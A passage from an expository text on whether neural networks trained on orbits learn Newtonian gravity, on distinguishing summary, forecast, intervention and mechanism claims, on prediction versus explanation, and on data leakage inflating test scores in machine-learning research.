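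The idea is easiest to follow in a simpler system that Vafa and colleagues also studied, in which a counter moves along a row of five squares. R moves it one square right and L one square left. Starting from the first square, the sequences R and RRL both end on the second, so they lead to the same state. The researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the network (train it further) on 100 sequences, each paired with the label of its final square, and then have it label new sequences. A network that keeps track of the square will label R and RRL alike, whatever the random labels are. Over many random labellings, it will also often give different labels to sequences that end on different squares. Both checks are necessary because a network that labels everything 0 passes the first but fails the second.

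The state of an orbit varies continuously, so the researchers measured how close the outputs were instead of whether they matched:

1. They made 100 small datasets, each of which paired 100 orbit sequences with numbers calculated from the state by a random linear formula.
2. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
3. They gave all 100 copies the same new sequences and measured how far apart the outputs were for each pair of sequences.
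4. They did the same with a simple comparison model that received the true state, and checked whether the network treated the same pairs alike.

The network often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

The comparison was not entirely fair. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the positions contain almost no information about that mass, but the comparison model received it directly. Vafa and colleagues largely removed this objection in a second version of the experiment. They trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal both masses, and gave it two labelled points from each test orbit, but it did about as badly as the first network.

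### The force test

The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions were poor, even though the researchers had rescaled the forces within each orbit so that the network didn't need the masses, only the direction of the star and how the pull weakens with distance.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to look for a formula linking its outputs to the masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r. They repeated the search on five random samples of the outputs.

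| Sample | Formula found, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample. This doesn't mean that the network contains these formulas. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression returns its best candidate even when nothing fits well. If no short formula describes the outputs, one would expect five unrelated formulas.

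The researchers tested a comparison model the same way to check that the task was possible. They gave it the true state, and it predicted the force in each new case by averaging the forces at the two most similar states in its training data. Symbolic regression on its outputs recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the data and the search were good enough to find the law once the state was known.

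This result also means that passing the test would have shown only that the transformer generalises from the right quantities, not that it had found Newton's law. A model that averages two neighbours contains no law, and its outputs follow Newton's law only because the forces in the training data did.

### Enough of the board to find a legal move

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why a model can forecast accurately without representing the true state. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and the discs already there determine which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves from millions of games, without showing them a board. The transformer's first choice for the next move was legal 99.9% of the time, which seems to require information about where the discs are.

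When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board itself, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The network had recovered "enough of" the board to choose a move. In the inductive bias probe, all five types of network they tried also confused two boards more often if the boards allowed the same moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the transformer scored 0.63 at telling apart boards with different legal moves and 0.46 at telling apart boards with the same legal moves.

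Training scores a network only on its prediction of the next move, so treating two such boards as one doesn't lower its score at that step. The same may be true of orbits, since a network can predict the next position by extending a curve through the past ones, without computing any force. The Othello results make this plausible, but they don't show how the orbit network made its predictions.

### Three changes to the network

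Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the features of the network that kept it from learning about force. They first suspected the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 0.014 astronomical units wide, and the network treated every bin as a separate symbol, much as a language model treats words. Before training, the network's representations of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones, so it had to learn from the data which bins lie side by side.

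Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa's group had released and found that it had learned only roughly how the coordinate bins are arranged. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from the network's internal code for its bin had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. They argue that a network with such a poor map can't calculate distances reliably, let alone an inverse-square force. They acknowledge that the network might store positions in a less direct form, and its accurate forecasts suggest that it did. Their first change was to supply the coordinates as continuous numbers instead of bins.

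Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous numbers and found that they worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to accumulating errors. To forecast 50 steps ahead, a network has to use its own outputs as inputs, and with continuous numbers a small error soon grew until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew away. Their second change was to add random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to compensate for them. With a suitable amount of noise, the continuous version forecast better than the binned version at every dataset size they tried.

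The third change was to shorten the network's memory. Newton's second law gives a body's acceleration, and over a short time step Δt this means that

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms give the planet's next position if it kept moving in a straight line at constant speed, and the last adds the bend that gravity causes. Two positions are therefore enough to calculate the next one, provided the network can work out the acceleration. Liu and colleagues trained some networks that could use only the last two positions and others that could use up to 100.

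### Reading force from inside the network

Liu and colleagues then used a linear probe to look for the force inside each network. As a network processes an orbit, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. To use a probe, a researcher records these numbers at many points along many orbits and fits a linear equation that estimates a physical quantity from them. If the equation's R² is close to 1, a weighted sum of these numbers gives the quantity almost exactly. Liu and colleagues probed every layer and reported the best result.

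They probed for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse: the lengths of its two axes, and a vector that points along the long axis and grows as the orbit becomes more elongated.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters | Long-range forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

An R² of 0.9 still leaves a typical error of 32% of the quantity's standard deviation, compared with 3% for an R² of 0.999. The change between the two extremes of memory was gradual, and each increase in memory made the force harder to read and the ellipse easier.

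Both networks could have calculated either the force or the whole ellipse. Every simulated star had the same mass, so the current position determines the force, and two positions determine the ellipse. The probes showed that the networks actually calculated different things. Liu and colleagues call the short-memory network Newtonian and the long-memory network Keplerian.

### Choosing by accuracy picks the curve-fitter

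The Keplerian network forecasts better because it can average out errors over many positions. In the simulation's units, gravity bends the path of a planet at distance 1 by about 0.04 in one time step. If each recorded position is off by 0.01, the straight-line part of the two-position calculation is typically off by about 0.022 in each coordinate, which is more than half the bend. An ellipse fitted to 100 such positions is much less sensitive to the error in any one of them.

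A researcher who trained both networks and kept the more accurate one would therefore discard the one that computes forces. A larger sample would solve the problem in the drug trial with 25 patients, but training on more orbits would not solve this one, because the long-memory network could still use more of each orbit.

Liu and colleagues chose a memory of two positions because they knew that Newton's law concerns acceleration, and forecast accuracy would not have led anyone to that choice. They describe their assumptions as simple and general, and they did build in far less than Lemos and colleagues, who supplied Newton's second and third laws. But someone studying a system with an unknown law would have to guess that a short memory was right and keep it despite worse forecasts.

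The two-position network should have an advantage in unfamiliar situations. If a passing body knocked a planet into a new orbit, this network would need only two positions after the encounter to predict the planet's path correctly, while the other network would still be fitting a curve mostly to old positions. Liu and colleagues expect an advantage of this kind but present it as speculation. The two-position network would probably still fail if the star became heavier, because every star in its training data had the same mass.

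### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

Vafa and colleagues had already objected to this kind of probe in their paper. A probe may be able to read many quantities from a network's internal numbers, but it cannot show which of them the network uses to produce its output. The result can also depend on how the researcher describes the quantity. They cite an earlier study of Othello in which probes gave different results depending on whether the board was described by colour or by whose turn it was.

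In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) simulated a pole balanced on a cart and used the exact positions and speeds as a model's internal numbers. They then corrupted the rule the model used to step forward in time. The model's forecasts were wrong, but a probe still read the physical state perfectly, with an R² of 1.

Trained networks can show a similar gap between the information researchers can read from them and the information that affects their output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a small transformer from which a probe could read how deeply a bracket was nested. Deleting this signal from the network's main internal channel had little effect on its behaviour. Other interventions suggested that the network did use the information to select which earlier brackets to draw on,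 so whether the information appeared to matter depended on where the researchers intervened. In a video generator studied in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), the layers from which physical information was easiest to read were not the ones that most affected the output.

The equation of motion is the best evidence that the two-position network uses the force. Given only two positions, the network can't forecast accurately without working out the bend in some form. Over a short time step, the bend is proportional to the force, though this approximation is rough where a planet passes close to the star. This argument doesn't apply to the long-memory network. It may compute its forecasts from the ellipse parameters, or the parameters may be readable for some other reason. A researcher could test this by altering the internal numbers that carry the ellipse and checking whether the forecast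 moves to the new ellipse.

### Later experiments on orbits

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained a transformer of almost the same size as Vafa's on 100,000 simulated orbits, again with binned coordinates and a long memory. They then fine-tuned it on the true force at 25 points per orbit to predict the force at the remaining points. Across five separately trained copies, the predicted force directions had an average cosine of 0.29 with the true ones, where 1 is exact agreement and 0 means no relation. In a related test on one elongated orbit, guessing the same direction regardless of the planet's position scored 0.39. These results support Vafa and colleagues' finding with new networks and a different dataset.

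Christou and colleagues also tested whether better forecasts come with a better internal record of acceleration. One version of their network, which took account of the bodies' distances and relative motions, had about a third of the forecasting error of a similar version without this feature. Linear probes for acceleration failed almost completely on both, with errors of 0.988 and 0.987 on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Liu and colleagues' long-memory network did much better, with an R² of 0.9 for force. Its continuous coordinates may explain part of the difference, but its task may also have been easier, because the stars in Christou and colleagues' study varied in mass.

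They also tested for invariance by adding a second planet that exerted no force, which left the first planet's true orbit unchanged. In one version of the network, the forecasting error for the first planet rose from 0.66 to 5.04 square astronomical units, about the same error as if the planet were assumed to stand still. The network had trained only on systems with one planet, so it may have failed because the layout of the sequence was unfamiliar, which makes the result weaker evidence about the physics it had learned.

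*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a different kind of network trained on simulated positions and velocities. The network's internal frequencies scaled with orbit size to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law. But a frequency is one divided by a period, so a network that reproduces each orbit's timing correctly will contain this relation almost automatically. The result confirms that the network learned Kepler's regularity, but it is not evidence that the network learned the reason for it.

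### Known answers and stronger models

All these tests require knowing the correct answer in advance. The inductive bias probe requires a list of the quantities that make up the state, and a linear probe requires a quantity to look for. Vafa and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, and Liu and colleagues say the same of theirs. A scientist with a network trained on a poorly understood system could use either method to check a proposed explanation, but the proposal would have to come from somewhere else.

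The orbit networks are also small by current standards and trained only on orbits, so their failures don't carry over to the strongest models of late 2026, which can design experiments and write down hypotheses. Vafa and colleagues also gave three leading language models of 2025 a list of positions and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces. The models filled in the missing values, mostly poorly. In a harder test of newer systems, *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) placed 12 language models in simulated rooms where one physical law had been altered, without telling them to look for it. GPT-6 Astra identified the law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its runs, and in 28.6% when it was told to look for the law and given a clue. None of the other 11 models did both in any run.

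Results are better when models are explicitly asked for equations. In *Unsatz*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) gave language models a budget for experiments on 80 simulated systems and asked for equations that would predict how the systems behave under new conditions, under interventions and over longer runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 48 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 on 38. In more than half of the failed attempts by the nine models, the model had run sufficient experiments but missed the right form of equation. When the models revised their equations, they tended to choose versions that fitted the existing data more closely over ones that predicted better.

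To pass this test, a set of equations must give correct answers about interventions, which the orbit transformer's forecasting score did not require. The equations still don't have to be the true ones. Of the 230 sets that passed, 224 had different terms from the true equations, and 25 had a different number of hidden variables.

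## Deciding what the finding claims

A neural network trained on planetary orbits can support a claim about where the planets will be next month without supporting any claim about gravity. An author therefore has to decide what to claim before testing it, and a reviewer has to know the claim to judge the evidence. Most claims about a fitted model fall into four kinds.

| Claim | What the author must show | What would refute it |
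|---|---|---|
| Summary of these data | Another analyst gets the same figures from the same data | The figures change on recalculation, or faulty measurement produced the pattern |
| Forecast for new cases | The model beats a simple baseline on cases that played no part in building it | It does no better than the baseline on new cases from the stated population |
| Effect of an intervention | The outcome changes when someone changes the supposed cause and nothing else | The supposed cause changes and the outcome stays the same |
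| Mechanism | Each part exists, does what the model says, and leads to the next step | A part is missing, or the outcome still occurs after someone blocks a step it supposedly needs |

### One blood marker, four claims

Suppose an AI program searches measurements of 3,000 proteins in stored blood from 1,000 people, half of whom have a certain disease. It picks out one protein, M. The level of M is above some threshold in 400 of the 500 patients and in 50 of the 500 healthy people. The authors could word this invented finding in four ways:

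1. **Summary:** "In these 1,000 samples, M was above the threshold in 80% of patients and 10% of healthy people."
2. **Forecast:** "Among healthy adults aged 50 to 70, adding M to age, sex and smoking history gives a better forecast of who will develop the disease within five years."
3. **Intervention:** "Lowering M in people above the threshold will reduce the number who develop the disease."
4. **Mechanism:** "M binds to a receptor on the walls of blood vessels, which lets white blood cells into the tissue, where they damage it."

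The search supports only the summary. All the patients were already ill when they gave blood, so the samples can't show whether M rises before the disease begins. Even a more modest forecast, that people with high M have the disease without knowing it, has to specify the population being tested, because its accuracy depends on who takes the test. In the study, 400 of the 450 people above the threshold were patients, or 89%. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease. If people with and without the disease exceed the threshold at the same rates as in the study, 80 of the 100 people with the disease will test positive, and so will 990 of the 9,900 without it. Only 7.5% of those who test positive will be ill.

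The four claims do not form a sequence in which each includes the one before it. If diseased tissue leaks M into the blood years before symptoms appear, M is a useful early warning, but lowering it will do no good. If nearly everyone has a harmful level of M, the level won't predict who falls ill, but lowering it would help. A mechanism can also be real but matter little. For example, M may let white blood cells into the tissue as described while something else causes most of the damage.

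Medical researchers often start with one of these claims and end with another. Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction or causality?*, examined 180 observational studies from leading journals in six fields and found that 46 mixed the methods or conclusions of predictive and causal research. Of the 47 studies that set out to predict, 14 interpreted their predictors as causes. One presented a dementia risk score and concluded that a high body mass index was somewhat protective. People often lose weight in the years before a dementia diagnosis, which could produce the same pattern without any protection.

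The problem was more common in a narrower sample. Romo, Barcellini and colleagues (2025), in *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature*, reviewed 40 studies of patients with drug-resistant tuberculosis and judged that 32 mixed prediction with causality. Sixteen studies began with a clearly predictive question, but only two kept to prediction in discussing their results. Of the 30 studies with a predictive question or a predictive statistical method, 19 suggested changing one of the predictors to help patients.

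Much of the confusion comes from wording. Romo and colleagues could not classify the question in 17 of the 40 studies, often because phrases such as "factors associated with" fit either aim. They advise researchers doing a predictive study not to recommend changing the predictors, since these may not be causes. For the blood marker, "M predicts the disease" is acceptable for a forecast, but "M is a promising target for treatment" makes a claim about an intervention.

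A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what would happen under each option. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021) warn in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* that the usual ways of building a prediction model don't provide this information. Researchers who want such predictions have to plan for them from the start.

### Labelling the claim

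Hofman, Watts and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, sort such work in a two-by-two grid. The first dimension is whether a study focuses on particular causes or aims to predict an outcome. The second is whether it looks at a system left as it is or at what happens when conditions change.

| | Focus on particular variables or effects | Focus on predicting the outcome |
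|---|---|---|
| Conditions stay the same | Descriptive modelling: what happened, and to whom | Predictive modelling: what will happen in similar cases |
| Conditions change | Explanatory modelling: how much difference a change makes | Integrative modelling: what will happen in cases unlike any seen so far |

An integrative claim about the marker might read: "A 60-year-old with M above the threshold has a 9% risk of developing the disease within five years, and a 6% risk if a drug halves M." This claim includes both a forecast and an estimate of the effect of halving M, and it is wrong if either is wrong. The Computational Social Science Lab, which Watts directs, says integrative work is still rare in the field.

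The grid has no separate place for a mechanism. A model can correctly predict the results of interventions and still have the wrong parts. This was true of most of the successful equations that language models wrote for simulated systems in tests by Ji and colleagues. An author who claims a mechanism has to state that claim as well as the finding's place on the grid.

Hofman and colleagues also propose that researchers label each contribution with its place on the grid and its level of detail. Detail matters because forecasting that about 100 of 10,000 people will fall ill is much easier than forecasting which 100. The label takes only one line, and reviewers can compare it with the paper's last paragraph, where authors tend to start describing predictors as causes.

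### Writing the claim so that it can fail

The claim "M plays a role in the disease" is compatible with almost any result. To write a testable claim, an author has to name the rival models and find a measurement for which they predict different outcomes.

Shintani (2026), in *AI to Learn 2.0*, illustrates this with molecules that bind to a surface and come off again. Let k₁ be the rate at which free sites fill and k₂ the rate at which full sites empty. The share of sites that are full after time t, starting from none, is

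b(t) = [k₁/(k₁ + k₂)] × [1 − e^(−(k₁ + k₂)t)].

After a long time the second bracket is 1, so the final share depends only on the ratio of the two rates. A model with k₁ = 0.3 and k₂ = 0.1 per minute and another with k₁ = 3 and k₂ = 1 per minute both end with 75% of the sites full, so measurements at that stage can't distinguish them, however many are taken. After one minute, however, the formula gives 25% for the slow model and 74% for the fast one, so measurements at that point can.

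The same reasoning applies to the blood marker. At least three accounts fit the original 1,000 samples, and they disagree elsewhere.

| Account | Blood taken ten years before diagnosis | People who never smoked | A drug that only lowers M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of high M damage the tissue | M already high | Link remains | Fewer people fall ill |
| Early disease releases M into the blood | M normal | Link remains | No change |
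| Smoking raises M and separately causes the disease | M already high | Link disappears | No change |

Testing old blood samples from people who never smoked would distinguish the account in which M does the damage from both of its rivals. Before testing them, the researchers could write: "Among people who never smoked, we predict that M was above the threshold ten years earlier in at least 30% of those who fell ill, compared with about 10% of those who did not. If the figure for those who fell ill is below 15%, we will withdraw the claim that years of high M cause the disease." A figure between 15% and 30% would be inconclusive. A higher figure would support the claim but not settle it, since an inherited trait that nobody listed could raise both M and the risk of disease. This is a reason to plan the drug trial as well.

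*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a guide that the user eggsyntax posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, gives similar advice to people who believe they have made a discovery in long conversations with a language model. It first tells them to give the work to a different model with no memory of those conversations, without revealing that it is their own, and to decide beforehand how much weight to put on the answer. They should then state a specific, quantitative hypothesis, design an experiment that could show it to be false, preregister the expected result (record it publicly in advance), and run the experiment. They should also look for predictions that other theories don't make.

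The guide says an idea needs these steps "to qualify as science". One commenter objected that scientists also run observational surveys, build instruments and fit curves to data with no hypothesis in mind, and that a theory can be valuable because it makes the same predictions as the current one more simply. Eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the stricter wording, fearing that readers who had fooled themselves would take any exception as permission to skip the test.

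eggsyntax is right about science in general. An AI search that finds M among 3,000 proteins, with no prior idea of what M does, is respectable exploration, and researchers can publish the result as a summary. The guide's steps become necessary once researchers claim that M forecasts the disease or causes it. Stating which kind of claim is being made therefore answers eggsyntax's worry without excluding exploratory work.

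Forecasts also need an advance record, even when they are tested on fresh data. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, give an example in which researchers tried to predict how widely a social media post would spread. Accuracy was close to 100% when they predicted whether a post would get at least 10 reposts. With the same dataset and model specification, the model accounted for only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts. Few posts reach 10 reposts, and if only one in a hundred did, a program that always answered "no" would be right 99% of the time. A team that tried both versions could publish only the near-perfect score.

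Hofman and colleagues therefore ask researchers to fill in a form in two stages. Before training, the researchers record the question, the outcome, the inputs, the source of the test data, the measure of success and the baseline. After choosing a model but before testing it, they record how they trained it, whether they have already seen the test data, and any changes to the plan.

Six doctoral students tried the form while predicting depression from a survey of American teenagers, and five saw clear value in it. But when interviewers later asked what they would do if the test score was disappointing, three of the six described steps that would have reused the test data, which would bias the score unless they reported it. The study shows how easily trained researchers can make this mistake, though with only six participants and no comparison group, it can't show that the form makes published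 results more accurate.

The timing of the record matters even more with automated search, because a program can try thousands of outcomes, thresholds and subgroups in an afternoon. A form filled in afterwards would look just like one filled in beforehand. The safest time to record the expected result is before anyone has collected the test data.

### Whether prediction is enough

Some scientists and philosophers see no need to go beyond accurate prediction. Their best case is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for 50 years. Boge and colleagues (2022) point out that AlphaFold2 succeeds without explaining how proteins fold. It predicts the chain's final shape, but a biologist may also want to know which parts come together first and why. Whether the program has learned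 some of the physics anyway has to be tested separately. But many researchers need only the shape, for instance to see where a drug might bind.

Breiman gave this attitude its best-known defence. He divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the data modelling culture assume a form for the process that produced the data, then estimate its parameters. The algorithmic culture consists of statisticians who treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well. Breiman thought statisticians had neglected this second approach. Vladimir Vapnik, who co-created the support vector machine (a method for sorting cases into classes), also made prediction the goal and treated what a model shows about the world as secondary. In psychology, Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued in 2017 that models built to explain behaviour often predict it badly.

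Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) observe in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* that social scientists have looked for causal accounts while often ignoring how well those accounts predict. Unlike a forecast, which events can show to be wrong, an explanation that nobody has checked against new cases may be only a plausible story.

Some philosophers argue that a model may need only a good record to be trusted, since scientists already depend on experts and instruments that they don't fully understand. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, discuss a version by Ortmann, who holds that relying on AI requires only established reliability. Juan Durán has defended a similar position, known as computational reliabilism, for computer simulations. There are precedents in medicine, where doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without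 a full account of how it works and still prescribe lithium without one.

Another argument for accepting opaque models concerns public funding. Zador (2026), in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay for The Transmitter, notes that the two main American agencies for science and medical research together spend more than $50 billion a year, about 250 times the budget of the National Endowment for the Arts. Taxpayers don't fund this research so that scientists can enjoy understanding things. Zador expects the public to be content if opaque models lead to drugs that work.

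Zador nevertheless defends understanding, arguing that a short theory carries over to new problems in a way that a large set of forecasts does not. One of the essay's examples is Newton's law of gravitation, which Zador says barely improved on the predictions of the old Earth-centred astronomy but also explained the tides. This simplifies the history, because Kepler's ellipses had already replaced the old system of circles and greatly improved the forecasts, but Newton's law still shows how a theory can carry over to new problems.

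A good record can also have any of three causes, according to King: the model has found a real causal structure, it has found a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or it has exploited an accident of its training data. Someone who relies on the record alone may not learn which applies until conditions change. A model's reliability is therefore always limited to some range of cases. Meeting Ortmann's condition can justify using the blood marker in clinics like those that tested it, but it gives no reason to expect the same accuracy after doctors start lowering M with a drug.

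Posner and colleagues object to treating prediction as the goal of discovery. They define a discovery as a mechanism that scientists can reuse, and explanation as covering as many observations as possible with as few mechanisms as possible. Predictions then come from running the mechanisms forward. The group expects better explanations to lead to better forecasts, because a model that relies on spurious correlations fails when conditions change. That is reasonable to expect in the long run, but it doesn't always hold. The long-memory orbit network predicted better than the one that computed forces, and a false equation can predict better than a true one when data are limited.

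Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warn that AI tools can produce illusions of understanding, in which researchers believe they understand more about the world than they do. The warning applies to AlphaFold only if someone mistakes a correct prediction of a protein's structure for knowledge of how the protein folds into it.

Heidari and Mohseni make the most demanding case, because they assume that AI is already more accurate than human researchers. Even then, they argue, people would need understanding to notice and correct failures, including the AI's, and to decide together what to do with the results. They also value understanding for its own sake. Their argument concerns what science as a whole must preserve, though, and they don't ask for an explanation before each use. They would let a treatment that works in trials go to patients at once, provided the scientific record marks it as "verified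 but not yet understood" and researchers give priority to explaining it. They admit that the effort spent explaining old results could have gone into finding new ones.

Much of the disagreement is resolved once each side says which claim it is defending. Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two separate qualities that every model has to some degree, and recommends reporting both. A single overall grade for the blood marker finding would hide any difference between the two. For example, a trial might show that halving M has a real effect, cutting the five-year risk from 6% to 5%, while a test for M adds almost nothing to a forecast based on age and smoking.

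Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, applies a similar distinction to opaque models, which nobody can read, using cancer genomics as the example. To turn a trained model into a mechanistic explanation, a biologist would have to match its components to genes, proteins and processes, and the relations between the components to how these work together. Ratti considers this impossible because accurate models tend to use too many features. But biologists also want to sort tumours into molecular types, and they can check a proposed sorting against clinical and laboratory measurements without understanding the model. So on Ratti's argument, an opaque model can still support a claim about classification, though not one about mechanism.

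The remaining disagreement is about relabelling predictions as explanations. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), which concerns language models that predict people's choices, accepts that prediction can be a central scientific achievement. It objects when researchers combine an accurate prediction with a plausible rationale and call the result an explanation, without further evidence to connect the two. The arguments of Breiman, Vapnik and Ortmann do not support that step, because all three defend prediction in its own right.

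### A shift towards prediction

Ratti also warns that biologists who adopt opaque models will find classification easy and mechanisms hard, and may gradually turn to questions they can answer with those models. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, looked for a similar shift across all of science. They collected 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 whose titles or abstracts named at least one of 255 machine-learning techniques, and labelled each technique by its usual aim. They classed linear and logistic regression as inference, which means learning how particular variables matter, and neural networks and large combinations of decision trees as prediction.

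Since about 2015, deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) has grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole in all four of the broad domains that Méndez Isla and colleagues compared. In the health and social sciences, the two kinds of regression have grown more slowly than the literature, but logistic regression is still the most common technique over the full period, appearing in 11% of the papers. They divide the change into two waves. Until 2021, researchers mostly trained their own networks and could describe them in a methods section. After 2022, the fastest growth was in large language models, many of which belong to companies that don't disclose the training data.

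The trend is less clear in the social sciences than overall. Yearly figures there show regression's share falling, but its share is stable or slightly higher when the years since 2015 are compared with the years up to 2015. Both can be true if the share rose for a long time and then fell. Authors may also have stopped mentioning such a routine method in their abstracts.

A larger difficulty is that the labels describe techniques, and a technique doesn't determine what a paper claims. Most of the tuberculosis studies that Romo and colleagues reviewed chose the variables for their models by how well they predicted, and many of these studies used regression. The opposite also happens. Daoud and Dubhashi describe a hybrid culture, alongside Breiman's two, in which researchers combine prediction with inference to estimate causal effects. The count is therefore good evidence that scientists' tools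 have changed, but only indirect evidence that their claims have. Measuring the claims would mean reading the papers one by one, as Ramspek's and Romo's teams did for 220 papers.

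## Checking that the pattern is real

Suppose the researchers who found the blood marker M had stored the healthy people's samples in a slightly warmer freezer than the patients' samples. If M breaks down faster in the warmer freezer, its level will separate the two groups even if it has nothing to do with the disease. Such a pattern is an artefact, meaning it comes from how people collected, processed or searched the data. No account of how M damages tissue could explain it, so researchers should rule out artefacts before they test any explanation. They can look for leakage, repeat the search on shuffled data, compare the model with a much simpler one, and look for shortcuts such as freezer temperature.

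### Leakage

A test score estimates how well a model will do on new cases. The estimate is too high if the model was trained on information it would not have in real use, a problem called leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight types of leakage in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score the model on the cases they trained it on |
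| Joint preprocessing | They copy rare cases to balance the groups, then split the data, so copies of one case land in both sets |
| Joint selection of variables | They pick the genes that best separate patients from healthy people in all the data, then set some of the data aside as a test |
| Duplicates | The same scan appears in the training set and the test set |
| Illegitimate inputs | A model uses prescriptions for blood pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure |
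| Testing on the past | A model trained on data up to 2020 "forecasts" the events of 2010 |
| Related cases | Tissue images from one patient appear in both sets, although the claim concerns new patients |
| Biased test sample | A study of autism leaves out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

Keeping the test data strictly separate prevents the first four types. The others can remain after a careful random split, and finding them takes knowledge of the subject. For instance, someone has to know why doctors prescribe a drug to see that the prescription reveals the diagnosis.

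Kapoor and Narayanan examined how leakage had affected research on civil wars. Several papers had reported that complex models, such as large combinations of decision trees, forecast civil war far better than logistic regression, an older method that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers that tested their forecasts on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four of these contained leakage, and they were the only four that claimed complex models did better. One team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two had wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and one had used inputs that stood in for the outcome.

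The advantage of complex models nearly disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. In the one paper where complex models stayed ahead, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the outcome than to a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nine of the 12 papers also gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One test set contained only 11 outbreaks of war, so a reported AUC of 0.85 was compatible with anything from 0.66 to 0.95.

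Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, according to *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a Princeton University website where the two researchers keep a running count of affected papers. As of May 2024, they had counted 648 in 30 fields. The proportion of papers affected varies widely, from 156 of 171 in a review of legal research to 18 of 122 in a review of neuroimaging. The count does not give an overall rate, because it covers only fields where someone had already looked for errors. It is probably too low, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

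There may be so many errors partly because researchers look for mistakes mainly when a model does badly. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a later post by Kapoor and Narayanan on AI Snake Oil, describes this habit and argues that a surprisingly good score should also raise suspicion.

More recent audits have also found leakage. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) examined 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity at the scalp, and found leakage in 61. The median best reported accuracy was 97% in papers with leakage and 86% in papers without it.

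Those papers differed in other ways too, so Racz and Csukly ran the same methods with and without leakage on three public datasets. One contains 12 minutes of recording from each of 14 patients and 14 healthy people, or 72 ten-second pieces per person. For the test with leakage, they split the pieces at random into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, which left about 65 of each person's pieces in the training data every time. A model could then succeed by recognising the person. A combination of decision trees was 97.5% accurate on this split, but 64.7% accurate when each person's pieces were all in the training data or all in the test data. A newer model, trained beforehand on a large collection of EEG recordings, fell from 98.3% to 73.1%.

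Data leakage also inflates accuracy in brain-scan studies. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, found only two that met all its standards for credible results. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when researchers split the scans by patient instead of by image slice.

Not all leakage does this much harm. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, introduced one error at a time into analyses of 2,047 datasets. Rescaling the variables before splitting the data, which textbooks commonly warn against, changed the AUC by no more than 0.005 on average. Choosing between models by their test scores raised it by 0.040, and training a model from ten random starting points and reporting the best test score raised it by 0.045. But Roth's datasets are mostly tables of unrelated rows, typically with about 1,900 rows each. The results don't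 apply to small studies with many recordings per person, where Racz and Csukly found much larger effects.

### Patterns found by chance

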